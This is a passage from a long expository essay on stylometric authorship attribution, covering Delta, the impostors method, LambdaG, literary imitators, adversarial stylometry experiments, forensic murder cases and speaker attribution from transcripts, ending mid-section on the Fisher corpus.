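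Delta also works on some drier prose. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (Iakovlev and Littvay, 2026) used the 100 most frequent words to compare legal reports that named analysts had written for the US Congress. Reports by the same analyst were clearly more similar to each other than to other analysts' reports. But each analyst wrote mostly about one subject (27 of Keith Bea's 29 short reports were about disasters and emergencies), which could have explained the similarity. So Iakovlev and Littvay also checked a wider set of reports, using three-letter sequences. On average, a report was more similar to its author's reports on other topics (0.83) than to other analysts' reports on the same topic (0.72).

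### Delta always names someone

Delta's ranking alone cannot rule out every candidate, so it puts one of them first even if none wrote the disputed text. Burrows was careful to describe a text as "less unlike" one author than another.

Most scholars think that one person wrote the Gospel of Luke and the Acts of the Apostles. In a study of the New Testament, Savoy compared these two books with each other and with the other Gospels, four of Paul's letters and Revelation, using eleven word lists from 50 to 800 words long. With every list, Luke was the closest text to Acts, but Matthew was the closest to Luke. When Savoy converted the distances into probabilities, the 50-word list gave Matthew a 94.5% chance of being the right match for Luke.

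Nobody takes that as evidence that Matthew's author wrote Luke, because the two Gospels share many passages almost word for word, and copied sentences contain the same function words. When Savoy removed Matthew and Mark, Acts became the closest text to Luke on every list. The shared passages were a good reason to remove them, but he knew about those passages in advance. Removing them also made it easier for Acts to rank first, because John was the only other narrative of Jesus's life left, alongside letters and a book of visions. Savoy himself says that readers should treat the probabilities with caution.

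### J. K. Rowling and "Robert Galbraith"

In July 2013 a reporter from London's *Sunday Times* asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, whether J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by an unknown "Robert Galbraith". The newspaper had an anonymous tip from Twitter. Scientific American's *How a Computer Program Helped Show J.K. Rowling write A Cuckoo's Calling* describes other clues. Rowling and Galbraith shared an agent and editor, and Galbraith, supposedly a former military policeman, was surprisingly good at describing women's clothes.

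Juola (2013) describes in *Rowling and "Galbraith"* how he compared *The Cuckoo's Calling* with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and with a novel by each of three other British women, the crime writers Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He cut *The Cuckoo's Calling* into eleven sections and found which novel each section was closest to on four features: the distribution of word lengths, the 100 most common words, sequences of four characters, and pairs of adjacent words.

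| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 (all James) |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Four-character sequences | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling was the closest match in 22 of the 44 comparisons. McDermid was closest in 14 and did much better than Rowling on character sequences. The two tied on common words, the kind of evidence Burrows relied on. Juola gave more weight to consistency. Rowling came first or second on every feature, while each of the other candidates did badly on at least one. *The Casual Vacancy* is about a parish council election rather than a murder, which probably made Rowling's match look weaker than it was.

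Juola (2015), in *The Rowling Case*, later turned this into a standard procedure with error rates. If Rowling was not the author, she would be equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth in a test of any one feature. She would then make the top two half the time, and in all four tests one time in sixteen, or about 6%. Juola assumed that a typical test names the right author 80% of the time. The true author would then make the top two in 96% of tests, and in all four tests about 85% of the time.

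Those figures give a likelihood ratio of 85/6.25, or about 14 in Rowling's favour. How convincing that is depends on the odds before the test. With a plausible tip and a shared agent, someone might have started at even odds and finished at 14 to 1 in her favour. Without the tip, Rowling would have been one of thousands of novelists. If the odds against her had started at 10,000 to 1, they would still have been more than 700 to 1 after the test.

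The ratio of 14 is probably too high as well. Juola assumed the four tests were independent, which he admitted needed more research. Frequent use of "of the" affects the counts of common words, word pairs and character sequences at once. If those three tests counted as one, the ratio would be about 4.

Juola wrote that the result was "suggestive" but did not prove anything, since someone else could have written like Rowling by accident or on purpose. If the closest match had been Rendell, that would have counted against Rowling, but it would not have shown that Rendell was the author, because Rendell was included only for comparison. The newspaper asked Rowling's agent, and within a day Rowling confirmed that she had written the book. Her confirmation makes the case a success with a known answer, but one success is a poor measure of how often the procedure fails.

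Juola did not use Delta, but stylo, a popular free program for stylometry, includes the Rowling case as a demonstration of Delta and similar measures. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same author?* (2024) criticises the demonstration because its comparison authors are not modern and wrote in a different genre. Against those authors, Rowling would be the closest match even if another modern writer had written the book.

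### The impostors method and *Frankenstein*

Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published the impostors method in 2014 to test whether a named person wrote a disputed text. The program usually runs about 100 rounds, each with a random half of the features and a random selection of impostors, which are texts by other people. The score is the share of rounds in which the disputed text is closer to something by the named person than to any of the selected impostors.

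The random selection is meant to break up coincidences. A stranger might resemble the disputed text because both use "upon" and "which" often, but that resemblance disappears in rounds that leave those words out. The real author should remain the closest match whichever words are used. Nini, Halvani and colleagues report in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (2024) that Koppel and Winter got good results on texts as short as 500 words, and that about 200 impostors from web searches could make up for not matching the genre.

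*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, by Lee Suddaby and Gordon Ross of the University of Edinburgh, is a fair example of current practice and uses both Delta and the impostors method. The novel appeared anonymously in 1818, and a few writers have argued that Mary Shelley's husband, Percy Bysshe Shelley, wrote it. Suddaby and Ross compared it with her six other novels, his two novels and his poetry, and works by seven other authors, including her father, William Godwin. Using 200 common words, excluding pronouns, they found that the Delta distance of *Frankenstein* was 0.642 from Mary Shelley, 0.840 from Godwin and 0.938 from Percy Shelley's novels. She remained the closest when they changed the number of words or switched to Cosine Delta.

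Suddaby and Ross then checked Delta on books whose authors they knew, treating each book in turn as anonymous and comparing it with the rest. Delta was right 96% of the time, and its only mistake was to attribute a novel by Thomas Love Peacock to Walter Scott. A support vector machine, a program that learns boundaries between authors from examples, was right 79% of the time. It also attributed both of Percy Shelley's novels to Mary Shelley, the mistake that would matter most in deciding who wrote *Frankenstein*. Suddaby and Ross sensibly gave its result for that book less weight.

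The impostors method gave Mary Shelley a score of 1, which means she won every round. Godwin scored 0.07 with three-letter sequences and 0.05 with words, and Percy Shelley scored 0. Suddaby and Ross had used books of known authorship to set the cut-offs for the word test, which rejects a candidate who scores below 0.20, accepts one who scores above 0.78, and is undecided in between. All eleven undisputed works by the Shelleys also scored 1 for the correct author.

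This is strong evidence that Percy Shelley did not write the book. The tests cannot rule out a smaller role, because they treat the novel as a single block. A scholar who studied the handwriting in the manuscript concluded that he contributed at least 4,000 to 5,000 of the novel's 72,000 words. The comparison also depends on only two of his novels. Suddaby and Ross left out his essays because the style was so different that including them made the tests less accurate.

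A perfect impostors score means that nobody in the comparison set came closer than the candidate. It is not a probability of authorship, because somebody outside the set still might. The impostors have to be plausible. Savoy's verification test on Luke and Acts also supported a single author, but his impostors were the same letters, visions and Gospel of John that had made Delta's task easier.

### LambdaG

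Nini and colleagues' LambdaG method gives a likelihood ratio instead of a share of rounds won. It uses the order of function words as well as their rates. A program replaces most content words with their part of speech, so that "the dog slept in the garden" becomes "the NOUN VERB in the NOUN". This removes most information about the topic and leaves mainly function words, punctuation and these labels.

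The program then builds a simple language model from the named person's known writings. The model estimates how probable each word or label is, given up to nine before it in the same sentence. The program also builds 100 reference models, each from the same number of sentences drawn at random from other people's writing. For every word in the disputed text, it divides the probability under the person's model by the probability under each reference model, takes the logarithm and averages the results. The score is the sum of these averages.

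Suppose the person's model gives "as" a probability of 0.6 after "as well", and the reference models all give it 0.3. That word doubles the odds that she wrote the text. If the next word is half as probable in her model as in the others, it cancels the gain. An analyst can therefore colour each word by how much it raised or lowered the odds, and check whether most of the evidence comes from one repeated phrase.

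The total usually overstates the evidence, so it needs calibration. Nini and colleagues ran the method on pairs of texts by known authors and used the results to convert raw scores into realistic likelihood ratios. They measured the effect with a penalty score, where lower is better and 1 means the ratios carry no information. Before calibration, the scores on their twelve collections of texts ranged from 1.6 to 18, so using the uncalibrated ratios would have been worse than ignoring them. After calibration, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.89.

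Of eight verification methods, including the impostors method, LambdaG had the highest accuracy on seven of the twelve collections and the second highest on four. It was right 95.5% of the time on chat logs and 90.6% on business emails. Its results were fairly robust to a poorly chosen reference set, but academic papers were still a bad reference for chat logs.

News articles were the hardest for LambdaG, which was right on 70.5% of them, while a neural network that used every word, including content words, was right on 81.2%. On forum posts where each writer's topic changed between texts, however, LambdaG got 87.3% and the network got 61.4%. The network probably relied partly on what each journalist covered, which would not help much against a forger who chose the right subject.

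On news articles, LambdaG rejected 463 of 1,331 pairs that were by the same journalist, about 35%, and accepted 322 of 1,331 pairs by different journalists, about 24%. The different journalists were not trying to sound like each other, but researchers have since run LambdaG on texts by language models imitating other writers.

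## What human imitators copy and what they miss

Morton's claim concerns people who try to write as someone else, whereas the journalists in those tests wrote as themselves. He held that an imitator copies the habits readers notice but misses how the author uses common words. Craig, in *Stylistic Analysis and Authorship Studies*, similarly places authorship research at a level of language "where imitation or deliberate variation can be ruled out".

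To check what imitators copy and what they miss, we need texts whose writer was trying to sound like someone else, and we need to know who that writer was. Novels that a second author finished, such as *Sanditon*, provide such texts.

### Finishing someone else's novel

Robert Louis Stevenson died in 1894, leaving thirty chapters of his unfinished novel *St. Ives*. Arthur Quiller-Couch added about 30,000 words, and the book came out in 1897. In *Never Say Always Again*, Burrows used Delta to look for the point where Quiller-Couch took over. He took 72,000 words of first-person fiction by each of the two men and 12,000 words by each of thirty other authors, matching the first-person narration of *St. Ives*, and counted how often the 200 most common words appeared.

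He then divided the novel into 129 overlapping segments of 6,000 words, starting a new one every 1,000 words, and measured how far each segment was from each of the 32 authors. Stevenson was the closest author for all but one of the first 98 segments, and Quiller-Couch was the closest for the last 31. The change came about 100,000 words into the novel, which fits what is known about where Stevenson stopped.

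The 128 correct answers out of 129 are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because neighbouring segments share five-sixths of their words. Only 22 segments would fit in the novel without overlapping.

The exception, segment 34, is a long passage of reflection and description in which the hero travels alone down the Great North Road. Stevenson wrote it, but by Delta it was closer to Quiller-Couch. Most of the novel is action and dialogue, and Burrows had taken his Stevenson sample from the romances. When he used Stevenson's sombre short stories instead, Quiller-Couch was still clearly the closest author to his own chapters, but Stevenson was the closest to Stevenson's chapters only on average. So the test could wrongly reject genuine Stevenson when the comparison texts were slightly different in kind.

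Quiller-Couch was a good choice for the job. He often ranked second in the chapters Stevenson wrote, so his ordinary style must already have been similar to Stevenson's. In the chapters Quiller-Couch wrote, Stevenson was a closer match on the whole than any of the other thirty authors. Delta can't show how much of this resemblance was deliberate and how much came naturally.

Burrows also looked for the words that best separated the two men. Of the 300 most common words, 83 differed significantly in both of the tests he used, when chance would produce about 15. He counted these words in twenty new segments, ten from the novel and ten from other stories by the two men, and grouped the segments by similarity, which separated the authors perfectly. The first three segments from Quiller-Couch's part of *St. Ives* formed a group, but the last two were grouped with his own stories. Burrows thought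 Quiller-Couch might have gradually lost sight of his model, as most imitators do. If so, the end of a long forgery would be the best place to look for signs of the imitator, though two segments are weak evidence.

Editing leaves a different pattern. D. H. Lawrence heavily rewrote *The Boy in the Bush* (1924) from a typescript by Mollie Skinner, an Australian nurse. Throughout the book, the word rates shift between being closer to his and closer to hers, and in some passages neither is clearly closer. When Burrows artificially blended two authors' word rates, the blend was sometimes closer to unconnected writers than to either author. A forger who alters a few sentences of a real letter may therefore be harder to catch with word counts than one who writes the whole letter.

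### Collins's last novel and a third *Alice*

Wilkie Collins also died with a novel unfinished. Walter Besant completed *Blind Love* (1890) from a long synopsis and notes that Collins had left him, and external evidence indicates that he took over after chapter 48. *Teasing Out Authorship and Style with T-tests and Zeta* (Hoover, 2010) compares four other novels by Besant with three by Collins, cut into 167 sections. Hoover removed personal pronouns and words mostly confined to one book, then ran a t-test on each of the remaining 6,600 or so words. The rates of 1,719 words differed significantly, while chance would produce about 330.

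Hoover added up the rates of Collins's 500 most distinctive words, and of Besant's, in every 1,000 words of *Blind Love*. The change after chapter 48 was so stark that, in his view, someone could have found it from the counts without knowing where to look.

Besant's most distinctive words were mainly function words such as "upon", "all", "but" and "then". Collins's list had more to do with how he presented speech, with words such as "answered", "asked", "suggested" and "resumed". A careful imitator could notice a habit like that, but other patterns are much harder to see. All nineteen number words on the lists were Besant's, and when the singular and plural of a noun were on different lists, the singular was almost always on Collins's and the plural on Besant's. Hoover did not know of anyone who had noticed this before, and an imitator cannot deliberately copy a pattern without noticing it.

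Hoover then tried Zeta, another of Burrows's measures, which counts only whether a word occurs in a section, not how often. A word's score for Collins is the share of Collins sections that contain it plus the share of Besant sections that don't. "Answered" appears in 89 of 90 Collins sections and is missing from 65 of 77 Besant sections, so it scores about 1.8 out of 2. Zeta mostly picks out less common words, and it also detected the change of author. But many of Besant's chapters shifted towards Collins, so Besant had picked up some of Collins's vocabulary. Some of it probably came with the plot, since "doctor", "governess" and "Miss" are all on Collins's Zeta list.

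Imitation did better in a study of *Alice Through the Needle's Eye* (1984), Gilbert Adair's sequel to Lewis Carroll's two *Alice* books. Somers and Fiona Tweedie compared it with the originals, using another children's story of the period and other work by both men as controls. The tests disagreed:

| Test | Did it separate Adair from Carroll? |
|---|---|
| Yule's K (how much a text repeats its vocabulary) | Yes |
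| Orlov's Z (another measure of vocabulary) | Yes, but it also separated Carroll's two books from each other |
| Principal component analysis of word frequencies | No, the main differences were not between the authors |
| Discriminant analysis of word use and vocabulary | Yes |
| Weighted cusums | No, in most comparisons |

The failure of the cusums means little, because they had also failed to tell Austen from her admirer. The failure of the principal component analysis matters more. Burrows used this kind of analysis to map Austen's characters, and it needs no information about who wrote which text. It can distinguish an author from a continuer, as when José Binongo used the fifty most common words to separate L. Frank Baum's Oz books from those that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote after him. In Adair's case, other differences between the texts were larger than the difference between the authors.

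In discriminant analysis, the tester labels the texts by author, and the program looks for the combination of measurements that best separates the labelled groups. It can therefore find a small but real difference that an unlabelled analysis misses. It can also find an accidental one, which is a serious risk with a single imitation and two originals. If a tester had an unsigned *Alice* story and didn't know whether to suspect Adair, the unlabelled analysis would be closer to the tester's situation, and its result would not have given any reason to suspect an imitation.

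### Untrained imitators

Besant and Adair were professional writers. In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, Michael Brennan and Rachel Greenstadt, computer scientists at Drexel University, tested what ordinary people could do. Fifteen people each supplied about 5,000 words of formal writing, such as essays and work reports, and then wrote two new passages of 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their own style. For the other, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and then described their day in the third person in McCarthy's style. None of them had any training in stylometry, and they spent only 30 to 40 minutes on the deception.

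The researchers tested three programs on groups of two to five writers. On ordinary samples, the first, which compared word lengths, letters and punctuation, identified the right author 95% of the time. The second used general measures such as sentence length and syllables per word, and was right 78.5% of the time. The third compared which synonyms writers chose, and was right about 92% of the time.

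When people hid their style, all three programs did about as well as guessing. When people imitated McCarthy, the programs named the real author less than 5% of the time on average. When McCarthy's own writing was among the candidates, they attributed between 68% and 91% of the imitations to him, depending on the program.

This is a bad result for stylometry but not a direct test of Morton's claim, because none of the three programs counted individual function words. The synonym program was designed to ignore the 319 most common words in English. The participants said they had used shorter sentences and simpler words to hide their style, and grim, descriptive language to sound like McCarthy. These habits are conspicuous, and the programs measured some of them.

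A larger experiment came closer to testing the idea that imitators miss common words. In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt recruited 45 people online and added a program that used 557 measurements, 403 of them the rates of function words. This program was the only one that stayed above chance when people hid their style, and it was generally about half as likely as the others to mistake an imitation for McCarthy's own writing. These results fit the idea, but the program also measured letters, punctuation and parts of speech, so function words may not fully explain its advantage.

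The method's accuracy on passages written to hide the writer's style was not much better than guessing. Brennan and colleagues advised against relying on stylometry in sensitive cases unless the chance that the writer disguised their style is negligible.

### How much of the drop was deception?

In both experiments, the programs learned each person's style from formal essays, then had to recognise it in a casual description of a neighbourhood or a day, so accuracy might have fallen even if nobody had been pretending. Some of the changes that Brennan and colleagues measured clearly came from the task. For example, the imitations contained more personal pronouns because the instructions told people to write about themselves in the third person.

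Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the experiment with new writers and added a control group, who were not asked to change their style. Choosing among ten candidates, a standard program identified the writers of 37% of the control group's texts, 22% of the imitations and 14% of the texts in which people hid their style. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

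The program's 37% accuracy without deception was far below the 82% that a similar program had achieved on the original 45 writers' formal essays, with forty candidates. The two figures come from different people, so they aren't strictly comparable, but most of the drop probably came from the change of task. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and deception cut the program's advantage over guessing from 27 points to 12 for imitation and to 4 for disguise. Each group had only 17 to 27 writers, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. Wang and colleagues confirmed that deception works, but concluded that the original experiment had probably overstated its effect.

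### Why results from honest texts do not carry over

Nearly every error rate for a word-frequency test measures how often another writer happens to write like the named person. Judging a suspected forgery requires knowing how often someone who had read that person's writing and tried to match it would succeed.

Suppose a bank's test accepts 95% of customers' genuine letters and 5% of letters by strangers. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19 to 1, in favour of the customer. If the only people who write false letters are forgers who pass 67% of the time, the best success rate of the McCarthy imitators in 2012, the ratio falls to 95/67, or 1.4 to 1. A pass is then almost no evidence that the customer wrote the letter.

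A failed test is stronger evidence than a pass. The test rejects 33% of the forgeries and 5% of the genuine letters, so a failure favours forgery by 6.6 to 1. But the control group suggests that the test rejects honest writers' work much more than 5% of the time when they write for a different occasion. If it rejected 25% of genuine letters, a failure would favour forgery by only 1.3 to 1.

A forger can also use the test. Someone working by ear probably can't keep track of common words, but software can. Gary Kacmarcik and Michael Gamon calculated that 14 changes per thousand words were enough to shift the disputed Federalist Papers from Madison to Hamilton. Brennan and colleagues point out that the calculation altered only the counts rather than the essays, so it doesn't show that the edited papers would read naturally. It does show how few words a forger would need to change after learning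 which ones decide the result.

### Killers who wrote as their victims

In several British murder cases, the killer sent messages from the victim's phone or email account to make people think the victim was still alive. Linguists compared these messages with the victim's earlier ones and, where they could, with the suspect's.

Danielle Jones, 15, disappeared in Essex in June 2001. Her uncle, Stuart Campbell, received text messages from her phone afterwards, and a jury convicted him of her murder in 2002. Coulthard gave evidence that the messages did not fit Jones's habits. One was entirely in capitals, though she normally wrote in lower case, and it left "the" out of "at the moment". Jenny Nicholl, 19, went missing in North Yorkshire in 2005. Messages sent from her phone after she vanished had "me" and "meself" where she wrote "my" and "myself". David Hodgson, who was convicted of killing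 her, also used "me" and "meself".

Christopher Birks killed his wife, Amanda, in 2009, sent messages from her phone to make it seem that she was still alive that day, and then set fire to their house. Grant listed the spellings and abbreviations that differed between the couple's earlier texts, and the later messages from Amanda's phone followed Christopher's habits.

These killers had lived with their victims or exchanged texts with them, yet they still got visible habits wrong, such as capital letters and the spelling of "myself". Morton expected imitators to copy the conspicuous habits, but a person in a hurry, who may never have thought about how someone else types, may not copy even those.

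Jamie Starbuck was a more careful imitator. He killed his wife, Debbie, in 2010, days after their wedding, and travelled abroad for almost three years while emailing her family and friends in her name. She liked semicolons, so he used them too, and a simple count of them would have made the emails look more like hers. But Grant and Grieve, who analysed the emails, found that he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than she did. A semicolon can join two complete sentences ("It rained; we stayed in") or set off a phrase that could not stand alone, and a writer may do one regularly and the other rarely.

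These cases don't show how often such imitations work, because a successful one might never lead to a trial. The linguists also had help that a bank or a newspaper would lack. The police already had a suspect, so the linguists had only two writers to compare, and in the Jones case phone-mast records indicated that her phone and Campbell's had been close together when the messages were sent.

Morton was right that imitation is usually incomplete. Quiller-Couch, Besant and Starbuck all kept habits of their own, and in the two novels the common words were enough to show it, given tens of thousands of words and good samples by both writers. But Morton was wrong to assume that imitators can't copy common words. Adair came close enough that one standard analysis missed the difference, and half an hour's effort by amateurs reduced the accuracy of a program that relied heavily on function words.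 Different imitators miss different things, such as a preposition, a plural or the use of caps lock. Someone else's habits in a message are therefore useful evidence that the named person didn't write it, but a message that matches the named person in every respect may just be the work of a careful imitator.

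## Why short samples and speech weaken the tests

The linguists in the British murder cases compared spellings and capital letters, not word frequencies. A text message is too short for a word-frequency test because a few words give a very poor estimate of how often a person uses any particular word.

### Chance in small counts

Suppose that "with" makes up 1% of a writer's words. If every word were an independent draw, her rate would still vary by chance from text to text. In texts of n words, the standard deviation of the rate would be

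√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is her usual rate, here 0.01. In 10,000 words this is 0.1 percentage points, so about two-thirds of her texts have a rate between 0.9% and 1.1%. In 200 words it is 0.7 points. She uses the word twice on average in a text that short, and about 13% of the time she doesn't use it at all. Because of the square root, halving the chance variation takes four times as much text.

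Suppose a second writer uses "with" for 1.3% of his words. In 10,000 words the expected counts are 100 and 130, and a tester who picks the writer for whom the actual count is more probable will be wrong about 8% of the time. In 200 words the expected counts are 2 and 2.6, and the tester will be wrong about 42% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Testing thirty different words, each of which separates the two writers as well as "with" does, lowers the error on 200 words to about 14%. That figure assumes that the words are independent and that each writer's habits never change, so the real error would be higher.

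Even an excellent marker is weak evidence in a short text. On the simple Poisson model, the absence of Hamilton's habitual "upon" from a paper of 2,000 words favours Madison by about 290 to 1. But Hamilton would leave the word out of more than half of his 200-word passages, so its absence from a passage of that length favours Madison by less than 2 to 1.

Shorter samples also weaken Morton's *Sanditon* test. The chi-square value for the admirer against Austen was 32.81. If every count in the table were a fifth as large, the value would also fall to a fifth, because the squared gap between each actual and expected count would shrink to a twenty-fifth and be divided by an expected count a fifth as large. The total would be about 6.6 with 5 degrees of freedom, which chance alone would exceed about 26% of the time, so the test would no longer detect the imitator. Even cutting the counts to a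 third would bring the value just below the 11.07 needed for significance.

The admirer would still use "an" twice as often as expected, but that would mean about six instances instead of three. Actual counts vary around these averages, so the test would still detect her in some passages of this length, though it would probably miss her in more than half. The six words make up roughly one in twenty words of ordinary English, so the admirer's reduced sample corresponds to about 800 words, a fairly long letter.

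More text by Austen would help very little. If the tester kept all of Austen's counts and cut only the admirer's to a fifth, the chi-square value would be about 8.0, which chance would exceed about 15% of the time. A bank with years of a customer's letters has the same difficulty when the disputed letter is short.

### Eder's search for a minimum length

In *Does Size Matter?* (2010), Maciej Eder ran an experiment to find out how many words an authorship test needs. He drew 500 words at random from each of 63 English novels, used Delta to guess who had written each sample, and recorded how many guesses were right. He repeated this with 600 words, 700 words and so on up to 20,000. Accuracy rose quickly as the samples grew, then levelled off. He judged the results poor below 5,000 words and "simply disastrous" below 3,000. Novels in other languages needed between 5,000 and 10,000 words, English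 and Latin poetry about 3,500, and Latin prose about 2,500.

Those samples were made of separate words taken at random from all over a book. When Eder used continuous passages instead, which is what a tester normally has, accuracy fell in every collection, and it fell most in the English novels. The formula above treats words as independent draws, but "you" clusters in dialogue and "the" clusters in description. A random sample mixes words from dialogue and description.

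He also built samples of 8,192 words from pieces ranging in length from two words to 4,096. The length of the pieces made little difference, although the long ones did slightly worse. This suggests that a tester could join twenty short emails into one sample, but only if the same person wrote them all, which may be in doubt in a disputed case.

*Does size matter?* (Eder, 2015), a longer version of the study, repeated some of the experiments with other classifiers and with sequences of characters or parts of speech instead of whole words. Some methods were much more accurate than others, but the method made little difference to the sample length at which accuracy levelled off. That length ranged from 2,500 words for Latin prose to about 5,000 for most novels.

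Eder then revised his answer. His earlier experiments had measured average accuracy across a whole collection, which hid large differences between books. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, his 2017 conference paper, tested 100 English novels by 33 authors separately, drawing 100 random samples from each novel at every length. Fewer than 2,000 words were enough for Henry James's *The Ambassadors* and many other novels. For John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, accuracy never levelled off, even in very long samples. The tests never attributed Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* to him at any length.

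Nobody could have predicted the trouble with *Catriona*, because a tester can discover that a novel is atypical of its author only by already knowing who wrote it. Eder suggested checking whether the wrong answers agree with one another, using the Simpson index, which is the sum of the squares of each candidate's share of the guesses. If all 100 samples go to one candidate, the index is 1. If 40 go to one candidate and 30 each to two others, it is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.34. The index for *Catriona* was low, which would have given a tester reason not to trust the answer. The index would not reveal the error if all of a text's samples went to the same wrong person.

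These later figures also come from words drawn at random from whole novels. Taking 2,000 words from across *The Ambassadors* averages out the changes of scene in a way that a letter of that length does not, so the minimum for a real letter is probably higher.

In *Question on sample size*, a post to a stylometry mailing list, Evans (2018) pointed out that the Federalist Papers average about 2,270 words each, and that nobody seemed to doubt the result even though someone had told him the minimum was 3,000. Hoover replied that he had had good results with texts of 500 words or fewer, but that his own tests almost always gave No. 55, Mosteller and Wallace's weakest case, to Hamilton. Eder answered that 100 words could be enough to recognise William Morris, while 10,000 were too few for Elizabeth Gaskell or Virginia Woolf. He also said that a few hundred words should separate Arthur Conan Doyle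 from Agatha Christie, but that picking Conan Doyle out of a group of crime writers would take many more.

So no single minimum sample length is safe for every case. A disputed message is the hardest to test, because it is short and anyone could have written it.

### What changes when the words are spoken

Voice analysis normally identifies a speaker from sound, and in good conditions it makes very few errors. Sometimes there is no usable sound, because the recording is gone, the line is bad, or the caller has disguised or cloned a voice. Testers then have only the words, and they have tried to treat a transcript as if it were a written text.

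Speech contains things that writers leave out or delete. Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023), in *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?*, list fillers such as "um", phrases such as "I mean", and the "uh-huh" with which a listener shows attention. People also break off in the middle of a word and start again. These habits may be quite personal, so counting them could help a test identify a speaker. But writing samples contain few of them, and Sandford and colleagues found in the 1990s that people also use ordinary words at different rates in speech and writing. In a 2023 competition that required programs to match essays and emails with interviews and speeches, every entry did badly. A tester comparing a suspicious call with the supposed caller's emails would face the same mismatch.

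The other person in the conversation also affects the counts. A question about pets gets "yeah" and "I do", and a request for advice gets a lot of "you". People also tend to adjust their way of speaking to match the person they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. It is unclear how steady anyone's manner is from call to call. Ward (2021), in *Individual Interaction Styles*, studied rhythm, pitch and similar features, rather than words, in recorded telephone conversations and found that most people had tendencies of their own, but that these were "generally far from stable".

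Transcription also affects the tests, because the transcriber chooses the punctuation and capital letters. The Fisher corpus, a collection of American telephone calls, comes in two transcriptions. Where one has "Yeah. I do. I have three dogs", which is three sentences, the other has the same words in lower case with no full stops. Average sentence length, which Yule measured, would therefore depend on the transcriber. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, ran a program that labels parts of speech on both versions of the same calls. It found 47,099 proper nouns in the version with capital letters and 21,793 in the other, partly because it recognised names such as the television show *Fear Factor* only when a transcriber had capitalised them.

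### Word pairs on the telephone

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs regular tests of speaker recognition. In 2001 it supplied transcripts along with the sound for the first time, and far more speech per person than in earlier tests, according to *Using Prosodic and Lexical Information for Speaker Identification* (2002). Doddington (2001), in *Speaker recognition based on idiolectal differences between speakers*, ignored the sound and counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words. This worked surprisingly well and improved with more speech. The success of the word pairs also depended on differences in sex and age between the speakers, so the method may have partly detected the habits of a group rather than of one person.

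Baker, Vogt and Sridharan (2004), in *Phonetic and Lexical Speaker Recognition in Reduced Training Scenarios*, describe how to score a disputed call by its word pairs. For each pair, the tester divides its rate in the named person's known speech by its rate in everyone's speech and takes the logarithm. If "you know" makes up 6 in every 1,000 of her pairs and 3 in every 1,000 of everyone's, it contributes log 2, or 0.69. The score is the average over all the pairs in the call. The best version counted each different pair only once, which stops a single repeated phrase from deciding the result.

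The method needs a lot of known speech because most word pairs never occur in a short sample. If a person happened not to say "you know" in two minutes, her rate would be zero and the logarithm would be minus infinity, as though she could never say it. Baker and colleagues therefore added a small fraction of the general population's counts to hers, much as Mosteller and Wallace had moved their estimates for "also" closer together.

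For example, suppose the general sample has 100,000 pairs, 300 of which are "you know", and the tester adds 1% of it to a woman's sample. If she has 400 pairs and no "you know", the combined sample has 3 in 1,400, a little below the general rate, and the phrase contributes −0.34. If she has 10,000 pairs and no "you know", the combined sample has 3 in 11,000 and the phrase contributes −2.4, because its absence counts for more in a larger sample.

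Baker and colleagues tested this with about 7.5 minutes and about 2.5 minutes of known speech per person, measuring the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The adjustment reduced the word-pair method's rate by 18% with the longer samples and 13% with the shorter ones. These reductions are relative, so a rate of 30% would fall to about 25% or 26%. A related method that counted sequences of speech sounds still had an equal error rate of 28% with 2.5 minutes, down from 41%.

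Counting words and sounds was more useful when added to ordinary voice analysis. Compared with voice analysis alone, combining all three lowered the equal error rate by 13.6% with 2.5 minutes of known speech and by 23.8% with 7.5 minutes.

Forensic researchers in the Netherlands have since reached a similar conclusion with simpler counts. Sergidou, Ypma and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing linguistic and acoustic information for automated forensic speaker comparison*, combined a modern voice-recognition system with a test based on frequent words and expressed the result as a likelihood ratio. They tried three ways of combining the two on a forensic dataset called FRIDA and on the Fisher calls. Accuracy improved for both sexes and across recording conditions, with the largest gains on intercepted calls with background noise. That makes sense, since noise spoils the sound of a voice more than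 the words, at least when a person can still make them out.

Words alone gave weaker evidence. *Likelihood ratio based authorship verification methods applied to forensic voice comparison tasks* (Brown, Nini and Kirchhubel, 2024) used transcripts of 97 people from West Yorkshire in four speaking tasks that resembled police work. It tested Cosine Delta, the impostors method and a method that compares which word or character sequences two texts share. The paper used the same kind of penalty score that Nini and colleagues used for LambdaG, where 1 means that the likelihood ratios carry no information. Most of the experiments scored below 1, but not all.

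### Three levels of topic control

The Fisher corpus allows a much stricter test than most collections because the organisers paired strangers and gave each pair a topic, such as affirmative action or eating out versus eating at home. It has 11,699 calls of up to ten minutes, and many people took part in several. Aggazzotti and colleagues used it to build pairs of transcripts. Each transcript contained everything one person said in one call, about 1,400 tokens including words and punctuation marks. They removed each speaker's first five utterances, where people introduced themselves, because the names helped the programs.

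A program had to judge whether the two transcripts in a pair came from the same person. The researchers made three sets of pairs:

- **Base.** No control over topic. The same-speaker pairs come from two calls by one person, and the different-speaker pairs from two calls by two people.
- **Hard.** One person discusses two different topics, or two people in separate calls discuss the same topic.
- **Harder.** The same-speaker pairs are as in the hard set, but each different-speaker pair is the two sides of a single call.

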